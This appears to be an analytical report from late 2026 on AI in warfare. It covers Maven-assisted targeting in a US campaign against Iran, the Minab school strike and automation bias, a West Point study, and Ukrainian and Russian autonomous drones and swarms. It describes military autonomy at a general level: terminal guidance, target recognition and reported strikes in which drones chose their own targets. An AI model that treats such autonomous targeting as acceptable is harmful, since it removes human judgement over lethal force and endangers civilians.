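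Other Army units describe smaller gains. Officers from I Corps, which adopted Maven in six weeks, told War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, that it had halved their staff's processing time. A general from the 18th Airborne Corps gave the system a "C" at a conference in 2024 and said the Army would welcome anything better, AFCEA reported. He also warned that AI models can "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. A twofold gain across a headquarters and a hundredfold gain in one exercise task could both be real, but the smaller figure is a better guide to how much faster a whole army will work.

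In a passage quoted by C4ISRNET, Probasco's brief also gives the corps' long-term goal, which is for the system and its soldiers to be able to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. A single commander making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each.

The war in Iran did not need anything close to this speed. At 300 to 500 targets a day, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have had 29 to 48 minutes for each target, and Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, surely had more than 20 people on the task. At 1,000 decisions an hour and one decision per target, a staff could approve every target in the 38-day campaign in 13 hours. Even if each target required ten tactical decisions, a day's strikes would have taken three to five hours. Aircraft,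 munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets therefore probably limited the campaign more than the speed of approval did.

### What an officer can check in 72 seconds

An officer reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute could read a summary of just under 300 words in 72 seconds, with no time left to look at an image. An officer who skipped the text could look at one satellite image, check its date, and confirm that the coordinates fall on the right building. If the software shows how far the blast will reach, the officer could also see whether it touches the house next door.

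The officer would not have time for slower checks, such as comparing images from several years, looking up the address, asking a second analyst, or watching long enough to see who goes in and out. There would also be no time to think seriously about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which the laws of war require an attacker to consider.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that British targeting teams divide the judgement about a strike between two advisers. A lawyer advises whether the strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose help the government needs for a peace settlement. Software could draft the legal summary, but the policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply and may need to know what a foreign minister said that morning.

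Supporters of the goal could reply that the 72 seconds are only an average. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 decisions are routine and take 30 seconds each. The 20 people would then have about 14 and a half minutes for each of the other 50. This is sensible if the software or the staff can tell which cases are hard. But the most dangerous mistakes occur in cases that look routine, such as a building that the database has listed as a naval facility for years.

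### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials put the number at 168 or more, according to Military Times. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though officials told The New York Times in March that an inquiry had found it responsible.

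The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's ideological army, and is still less than 100 yards from a naval installation. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had its own website.

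Pentagon officials told Bloomberg how the school became a target anyway. According to NDTV's summary, American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day. President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening attack had also shortened the time for finalizing the list.

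Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, and the rules did not require them to.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, which suggest that an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or perhaps nobody looked at it closely. The image's age matters for the 72-second problem because an officer might have recognised a school playground in a recent image within seconds, but even an hour of study would not have helped if the image was taken before the wall went up.

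The available accounts do not establish what part AI played. Officials told The New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed human error. Klare, writing in May, called AI's role unclear. By October, Bloomberg had reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI, bad intelligence and old images had all contributed. Officials said some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

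Nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school on its own, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. The wrong entry was in the database before Maven read it, and a human planner using the same database could have made the same mistake. The officials describe something closer to automation bias, in which people didn't check something themselves because they wrongly assumed a machine had. If that account is right, the software contributed to the strike even though it worked as its makers intended.

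AI could also have prevented the strike. Software that compares a building's recorded purpose with recent images might have detected a football pitch inside a "naval facility". After the attack, Palantir reportedly changed its software to recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to rule out a target. This safeguard is useful, but if it works well, officers will have one more reason to assume that no errors remain.

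The size of the campaign made at least one mistake of this kind likely. If one in 1,000 entries in a targeting database is wrong, a list of 13,000 targets drawn from it will contain about 13 errors. Finding them takes people or software with the time to check entries and the authority to flag them.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in this strike and in another on the same day. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Its finding is not legally binding. The Pentagon has not published its own report, and its officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the government had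 still not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of reporting by The Atlantic. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the public account of AI's role rests mostly on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame the software or the people who cut the staff.

### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

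Kahn and her colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on what the officials described. In May 2025 they asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. For comparison they used 702 members of the public, aged 25 or younger with some university education, from a survey Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022.

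Participants had to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

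The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer. The public did so in 9.0% of the rounds with AI advice (143 of 1,592), and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rate was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

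The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them. The public showed no clear response to either factor.

The study also reports that cadets and the public alike rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. But this figure seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the same answer as the AI, so a cadet who was right from the start would count as having rejected good advice. The 45% is therefore weak evidence of how common harmful distrust is. Distrust can do harm, though. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the cruiser that shot down the Iranian airliner in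 1988 had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

The gap in automation bias between the cadets and the public is probably real, but its cause is less certain. The researchers suggest that the cadets may have learned better habits from their training. But the cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and people who are good at a task have less reason to defer to a machine. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust as easily for the three years between the surveys, during which millions of people saw chatbots give wrong answers that sounded confident.

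The experiment probably understates the risk in combat. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which encourages independent thinking, whereas an officer using Maven starts with the machine's list. Participants also had the evidence they needed on screen. At Minab the screen apparently showed an old classification, so even an officer with perfect judgement might have approved the target. The experiment's AI was also wrong about half the time, much more often than an army would tolerate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row may therefore be more likely to miss a bad one.

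The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff made this kind of error, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

Real targeting teams have advantages that the cadets lacked, including experience, colleagues and lawyers. Experiments in which teams of serving officers review hundreds of mostly correct recommendations would show how much these advantages help. The West Point study is good evidence that automation bias varies between groups and that training may reduce it, but it does not show how often officers in the Iran war approved a target they should have refused.

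### "People make every final decision"

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and that people keep the final authority over what to strike and when. No public account of the campaign, including those of Minab, contradicts him.

His reply has some merit, because a person who approves a strike can be held responsible for it and can refuse if something looks wrong. An officer from I Corps also told War Room that saving staff time lets the Army pay its officers "to think rather than to process the data". In Iran, however, the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets, so at least some of the time saved was used to hit more targets sooner.

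On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a very short kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before the strike.

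The commission opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face, and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison probably had less than 72 seconds, but he made the right decision because he could see the man's face. An officer looking at a label on a map lacks that information, however long the deadline is. Slowing down helps only if the officer uses the extra time to get better evidence.

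The rules that commanders set beforehand matter as well. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the commission that if commanders have accepted a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that limit. Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that searched databases for suspected militants in Gaza, may be an example. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each person it named. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post investigation, and attribute the way the system worked to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Their evidence is a single newspaper account, so the dispute isn't settled.

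A low threshold for evidence can also create time pressure. Suppose 20 analysts have eight hours each to check a list. With 160 names, they can spend an hour on each. If their commander accepts weaker evidence and the list grows to 1,600, they have six minutes per name, even though nobody has ordered them to hurry and a person still approves every name.

The witnesses proposed several ways to find out how well human approval works. Klasing wanted the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not currently require. Mysyshyn called for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged the military to consider whether it can audit a system's decisions afterwards, but warned that this may be difficult with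 complex AI. Feldstein asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, if at all. A review by the Pentagon's inspector general in May had found that the Pentagon had lost or reassigned staff responsible for protecting civilians, and that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

The most useful figure for judging the commanders' reply would be the number of recommended targets that officers rejected, with their reasons. Their approval would mean something if they rejected one target in ten, but a rate of one in 5,000 would suggest either that the recommendations were extraordinarily good, which Minab makes harder to believe, or that officers were seldom in a position to refuse.

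## Drone swarms and autonomous strikes in Ukraine

In the Iran campaign, the software ran at headquarters and officers approved its recommendations. In Ukraine, much of the software runs on the drone, so the war is a better test of hyperwar's strong claim that machines will act without human involvement. Drones there now carry out several parts of a strike alone. They took over most of these parts because jamming kept cutting the radio link to the pilot. The slowness of human decisions was a much smaller factor.

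CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the Ukrainian side up to the end of 2024, using dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. It concludes that autonomy in the strict sense had not yet reached the battlefield, because drones seldom found, selected and attacked targets without human help. Many interviewees make or sell these systems, so the performance figures are probably best-case.

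### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming can block both satellite positioning and the pilot's commands. The simplest remedy is a kind of cruise control. On VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, the pilot brings the drone to a steady height and switches the mode on. The drone then keeps its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.

Long-range drones have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the Russian border. Their onboard computers compare what the camera sees with stored satellite images and terrain data to locate the drone and steer it along a route that usually has more than 1,000 points. People plan that route in detail. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, described getting a 15-to-20-page plan that covers the mission minute by minute. When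 CSIS wrote about the Lyutyi, a person still flew most of its final approach.

Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that AI kept the drones stable and improved their flight paths but made no decisions about targets.

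### Recognising a target

Target-recognition software detects, classifies and then tracks objects in the camera picture. According to CSIS, the range at which Ukrainian drones can do this grew from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and 2 km in ideal conditions. The company ZIR System makes a module the size of a bar of soap that can label infantry, trucks, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans.

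Soldiers have been less impressed than manufacturers. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful when a target was already burning. CSIS reports that AI can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy invents new ones.

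Recognition works better with sound than with images, because few things sound like a cruise missile, while many things in a field near the front look a little like a truck. Zvook, a network of microphones covering about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, detects low-flying drones and missiles with a false positive rate of 1.6%, according to CSIS.

### The last 500 metres

The most widespread form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which software flies the drone on the last stretch to its target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a company that makes AI modules for drones. A pilot flew the drone by hand and picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat this software controls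 the last 500 metres.

A lock-on distance of 500 metres makes sense because the portable jammers that protect Russian vehicles and positions have a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the drone no longer needs its pilot when it enters the jammed zone. The software also removes the signal delay, which can reach two or three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

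According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% and lets one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, who succeeds 30–50% of the time, the gain is much smaller, about 1.4 to 2.7 times. These figures come from interviews, not from a trial comparing the same pilots with and without the software.

Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about speed. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds whether a person or a computer is steering. The software raises tempo by making a hit more likely, so a crew needs fewer attempts, but no single strike arrives sooner.

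### Who picks the target

A person chooses the target in these strikes. Smith recalls in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the systems he examined in March 2026 could navigate, keep going despite jamming and complete an attack, but still needed a person to select the target. Ukraine's Arms Monitor (2026), a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons, reported in April that people also decided whether armed robotic systems opened fire. Soldiers said this was because the machine might misidentify a target or attack civilians.

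Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who has a commercial interest as the founder of The Fourth Law, expects this to change. He argues that Ukraine will lose if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". His argument is strongest for defence against incoming drones, where a crew may have to deal with many at once. It is weak for the strike he demonstrated to NPR. The pilot needed only moments to choose the car, so the hours and days he cites must come from planning and getting permission.

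The technical step from guided strikes to autonomous ones is small. A drone that can recognise a truck and lock on to it has most of what it needs to attack the first truck it sees. Whether a pilot still chooses the target therefore depends mostly on the rules and on how far the pilot's commander trusts the recognition software.

### From a sighting to a strike

Delta and its video tool Vezha give everyone the same map so that units can see each other's drone sightings in time to use them. CSIS reports that software ranks the live video streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts look first at a drone watching an assault and last at one over an empty field. It also reports that the Vezha team saves its heaviest computer analysis for footage that people find hard to read, such as blurry pictures from high altitude.

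Griselda, a Ukrainian data-analysis program, adds to the same map by searching intercepted Russian calls and soldiers' group chats for mentions of enemy equipment. A nearby operator can then send a drone to check. The company's founder claims it removes 99% of the human labour from this work.

The map can also connect weapons of very different ranges. In a 2024 demonstration, a Ukrainian team launched an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone about 40 km behind the front. It flew another 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian Buk air-defence battery and sent back its coordinates. A HIMARS rocket launcher then hit the battery.

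The reporting stage now takes seconds. Zvook's detections typically appear in Delta within 12 seconds, and ePPO, a phone app civilians use to report drones and missiles, puts a sighting on the air-defence map in two to seven. NV puts the time for a whole drone strike at three to five minutes, at most half the ten-minute limit the US Air Force was aiming for in 2003. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 5 to 8 km in three to five minutes. To strike a target several kilometres away that quickly, a crew must spend most of the time flying or already have a drone in the air, so better software can't save much more time.

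### A mission with three drones

Software also coordinates drones within a group. Swarmer, the leading Ukrainian company in this field, has a Ukrainian founder, Serhii Kupriienko, and an American branch. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission.

A person first marks the area to attack. A reconnaissance drone flies ahead and maps a route to the Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. Once the group has identified a target, a person authorises the attack. The drones then determine among themselves which one will strike and when. If Russian soldiers shoot one down, another takes over its task.

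The software decides which drone goes first, something two human pilots sitting side by side could settle in a few seconds. A person still makes the important choices of where to look and whether to attack, so by the definitions used for single strikes, that person is in the loop.

The main benefit is a smaller crew. Both The Decoder and Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* report that such a mission needs three people (a planner, a navigator and a drone pilot) instead of nine. Defense One's account relies on the company, and neither article mentions an independent check. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. If the same three people could run a group of eight, the saving would matter far more to an army short of soldiers.

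Swarmer's executives describe the human role in different ways. Alex Fink, who heads the American company, told AFP, in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, that its systems can either send several drones to an area where human pilots take over for the attack or strike targets that operators have selected. He did not think the technology could be trusted to decide what counts as a valid target.

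Kupriienko went further in interviews quoted in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). He described sending ten drones to an area with orders to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment. He compared this to a "kill box", NATO's term for an area in which forces may attack without further coordination. As with rocket artillery, he said, whoever assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians there. He also said that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but not when a swarm does.

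The ten drones in his example would be an autonomous weapon, and their operator would be out of the loop. The comparison with artillery also leaves out the delay between launch and strike. A rocket lands a minute or so after launch, while the officer's knowledge of the area is still fresh. Drones that search for 20 minutes may encounter a civilian car that was 20 km away when the officer checked.

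### A hundred missions or a hundred thousand

Published counts of Swarmer's missions differ widely. According to The Decoder, Ukrainian sources reported more than 100 missions, usually with three to eight drones, and the largest test used 25. Euromaidan Press also reported more than 100 swarm missions in 2025. But that September, Kupriienko told Defense One that soldiers had used his software in more than 70,000 operations. By May 2026, Kryzhanivska was reporting more than 100,000 missions since April 2024.

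The two kinds of count probably measure different things. The smaller one seems to cover missions in which drones divided the work among themselves, and the larger one any mission that used the company's software, including those in which pilots took over for the attack. This is a guess, because neither Kupriienko nor the articles explain the difference. The company also had a reason to prefer the larger number, since it listed on Nasdaq in March 2026 and raised about $15 million.

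The larger figures do not show rapid growth either. The total rose from zero to 70,000 missions in the 17 months to September 2025, or about 4,100 a month. The next 30,000 took seven or eight months, which is about the same rate. If the company's totals are roughly right, armed units are using its software steadily, but not much more than they did before September 2025.

### The test near Bakhmut

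On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian test two years earlier had gone much further than anything Swarmer describes. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer who now makes drones. He spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

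In his account, a team sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and switched them into a "Terminator mode". From then on the team had no link to the drones and saw no video. The drones searched a defined area and attacked whatever they found. Afterwards people flew other drones over the area and saw that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*

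Nobody else has confirmed this. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, said in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't. An earlier Small Wars Journal item, *Line Crossed?* (2026), used the word "confirmed", but only for the manufacturer's own claim.

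Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the story, because he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules and is building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones. But he also wants government contracts, so he takes some risk by describing a test that his government would prefer not to discuss. He told reporters that after a launch "we know everything will be dead", but the ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, at most three targets. The other drones may have missed, found nothing, or attacked the same targets twice. Since the drones sent no video, the inspection flights could show that the soldiers were dead but could hardly prove what had killed them.

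The test is still plausible. All the parts existed by mid-2024, and a front-line area with few civilians left would be an obvious place to try them. If it happened as Kokhanovskyy described, the drones were autonomous weapons with a cruder instruction than Kupriienko's, which at least specified tanks and jammers.

Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. The August article in Small Wars Journal says the rule bans any use of AI in the final stage, but this can't be literally right, because it would ground every drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres.

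The rule leaves much unsettled. CSIS found that Ukrainian law and policy contained no definition of "autonomy" or of an autonomous weapon, and UNITED24 Media reports that the country still has no official policy on deploying such weapons. If a pilot locks on to a truck at 500 metres and then loses the link, nobody can correct the mistake if the truck turns out to be an ambulance, even though a person verified the target. Officers also have to decide for themselves whether verifying an area is as good as verifying a target.

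Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the machine. The Iran campaign raised the same concern about automation bias. The concern applies less to a pilot who finds the target personally than to an officer who approves a list of targets.

### Russian drones without a modem

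Russia may have gone further than Ukraine in regular use of autonomous drones. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. This drone, the V2U, carries a warhead of up to 3 kg over 40 to 60 km.

The best evidence of autonomous strikes comes from wreckage. V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile-phone networks, so operators could have stayed in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have redirected them or called them back. They did have a powerful Nvidia computer and image-recognition software. This equipment is better evidence that the drones chose their own targets than the missing modem is, because a drone without a modem could also fly blindly to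 fixed coordinates.

CSIS also cites an attack in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones' own decision. But the attack came before the examples with modems, so an operator might have given the order. The evidence that the V2U operates autonomously is stronger for late 2025 than for the May attack.

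V2Us also fly in groups of six or seven with coloured markings on their wings. If air defences destroy one, the others scatter and regroup. CSIS thinks the drones may use their cameras to recognise one another by their wing markings, which would let them coordinate without radio. This fits what observers have seen, but it is an inference. Swarmer's drones communicate by radio, so the Russian method, if real, would be harder to jam. It would work only while the drones stay in sight of one another.

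Most Russian drones are far less independent. The Molniya, a fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood first built in volunteers' garages, has a homing system much like The Fourth Law's. The operator picks a target, and the drone continues the attack if the signal fails. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognizing what the object is. The first models cost around $300, against about $50,000 for the Lancet, Russia's best-known strike drone. In September 2025 Russian forces launched roughly 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets.

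A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where staff choose the target and send its coordinates and picture to the Russian Lancet. One operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. However, Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a Ukrainian naval drone thought a person had been steering it, so Russian manufacturers' claims deserve the same caution as Ukrainian ones.

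Claims about drone swarms deserve the most skepticism. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a Russian drone manufacturer, began promoting a jet drone that would command a group of ten smaller ones. CSIS found no evidence that the company ever fielded such a system, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen one. By August 2025 industry observers expected Kronshtadt to go bankrupt.

### Why large swarms have come slowly

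Kupriienko uses a strict definition of a swarm, in which every drone knows everything about all the others and can decide without a leader. That puts a heavy load on the network. Eight drones form 28 pairs that have to stay informed about each other, 25 form 300, and 690, the largest swarm that Kupriienko says is now possible, form more than 237,000. Broadcasting each message to many drones reduces the load, as does splitting the swarm into smaller groups, which he says Swarmer does. But the drones still have to share the same radio frequencies while an enemy tries to jam them. In April 2026, Swarmer announced a partnership with the radio manufacturer HIMERA to get radios that better resist jamming. Swarmer's recent work has been on groups of ten or more small drones, which is a better guide to present practice than 690.

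Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers often interfered with its drones.

Cost has slowed the adoption of even the simplest AI modules. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, put the price of basic AI targeting at about $150 per drone. A $500 drone that hits its target 15% of the time would cost about $3,300 per hit. If the module raised the success rate to 75%, as CSIS's figures imply, a hit would cost under $900. The module would pay for itself at a success rate of 19.5%.

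Many Ukrainian units turned down AI-guided drones. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that the drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. Another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, units configured them badly, and the drones missed. The modules probably worked much less well when ordinary units used them than the interviews with manufacturers suggest.

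Russia then began to use a simpler technology, connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, said fibre-optic drones turned out to be far more effective than AI targeting. The cable weighs the drone down and ties it to one pilot, so it solves the jamming problem but does not help create swarms.

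Recognition errors matter more in a swarm, because a drone that mistakes a puddle for a vehicle can pass it to nine others as a confirmed target, and the army may lose ten drones instead of one. Kupriienko accepts that mistakes can spread this way, and says his company tries to trace every error in testing, as makers of self-driving cars do.

### The situation in late 2026

Drone swarms were still "in the testing phase" in 2026, Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's A1 centre for AI, told AFP. Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, expected mass deployment in the coming years. Azhnyuk, who sells autonomy technology himself, said swarms were "totally overhyped" because they make a good science-fiction story, and argued that navigation, target selection and attack matter more.

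Ukraine was routinely using robots without soldiers beside them. In April, President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October, more than four times as many as in January. But most of these were supply runs, and unmanned vehicles usually have a remote driver. In a similar all-robot attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, people controlled every machine remotely.

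Russia was also expanding its use of AI. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who helps command Ukraine's air defence, said in October that Russia had fitted its jet-powered Geran-4 drones with machine vision, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. He also suspected that Russia was using AI to plan raids, because the waves over Odesa came so close together, but he described this as his own assessment. In early December, the American military analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, and that the recognition software still made many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Such errors can kill people when the drones are used against cities.

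Ukraine is also bringing AI into command decisions. At the end of September the defence ministry presented SPECTR, a program from Tsvok's centre that analyses battlefield data, predicts Russian moves and suggests options to commanders. Several units are testing it. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, but the ministry describes SPECTR as a decision-support system.

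Air defence is the most likely place for machines to start choosing targets regularly. Kasapoglu (2026), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, puts the average success rate of Ukrainian interceptor drones against Shahed-type drones at 70%, with some AI-assisted units reporting up to 95%. At those rates, 30 of 100 drones would get through on average, compared with five against the best units. AI may not explain the whole gap, because the best units may also have the best pilots. Choosing targets is easier in the air than on the ground because civilian airliners no longer fly over Ukraine and a mistake usually wastes only a cheap interceptor. Even so, Kokhanovskyy's planned battery of 64 interceptors requires a person at the last step.

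## How fast forces can move, strike and resupply

An interceptor drone has only minutes to reach its target, but most military movement takes much longer. Software can shorten the planning before an attack, but it does little to speed up ship crossings, soldiers' marches to the front or missile production.

### Travel times

The drone, missile and ship speeds in this table are round figures for common types. The ground force moves at 70 metres a day, the average that CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* gives for Russia's offensive towards Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine. The last column shows how much shorter the whole operation would be if planning took one minute instead of 19, roughly the gain in the third round of the US Air Force's DASH experiments.

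| Movement | Arithmetic | Travel time | Cut in total time from faster planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone, 10 km | 10 km ÷ 100 km/h | 6 minutes | 72% |
| Ballistic missile, 1,000 km | √(2 × 1,000,000 m ÷ 9.8 m/s²) = 452 seconds, plus a minute or two under power | about 9 minutes | 64% |
| Cruise missile, 900 km | 900 km ÷ 880 km/h | 61 minutes | 22% |
| Warship, California to Taiwan, 11,000 km | 11,000 km ÷ 37 km/h (20 knots) | 12.4 days | 0.1% |
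| Ground force, 10 km | 10,000 m ÷ 70 m a day | 143 days | less than 0.01% |

The ballistic missile formula gives the flight time of an object launched at 45 degrees that lands 1,000 km away, about the distance from western Iran to Tel Aviv. The result is approximate because the formula leaves out air resistance and the curve of the Earth.

Faster planning makes the drone strike more than three times as fast but shortens the Pacific crossing by only 0.1%. Even that overstates the gain, because a staff can plan while the ship is at sea. A destroyer could sail at 30 knots and arrive in about eight days, but it would burn fuel much faster and need to refuel from a tanker on the way.

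Faster weapons also cost more. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) puts the cost of an Iranian Shahed-136 drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and an Iranian ballistic missile at $1 million to $2 million. At about 180 km/h, the drone takes five and a half hours to cover the distance the missile covers in nine minutes. A country that wants thousands of cheap weapons therefore usually has to accept slow ones, which give the defender hours of warning if its radars detect them early.

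### The front in Ukraine, in metres per day

CSIS measured the straight-line distance that the front moved in four Russian offensives:

| Offensive | Period | Distance | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokrovsk | February 2024 to January 2026 | just under 50 km | 70 |
| Chasiv Yar | February 2024 to January 2026 | about 10 km | 15 |
| Kupiansk | November 2024 to January 2026 | about 9.5 km | 23 |
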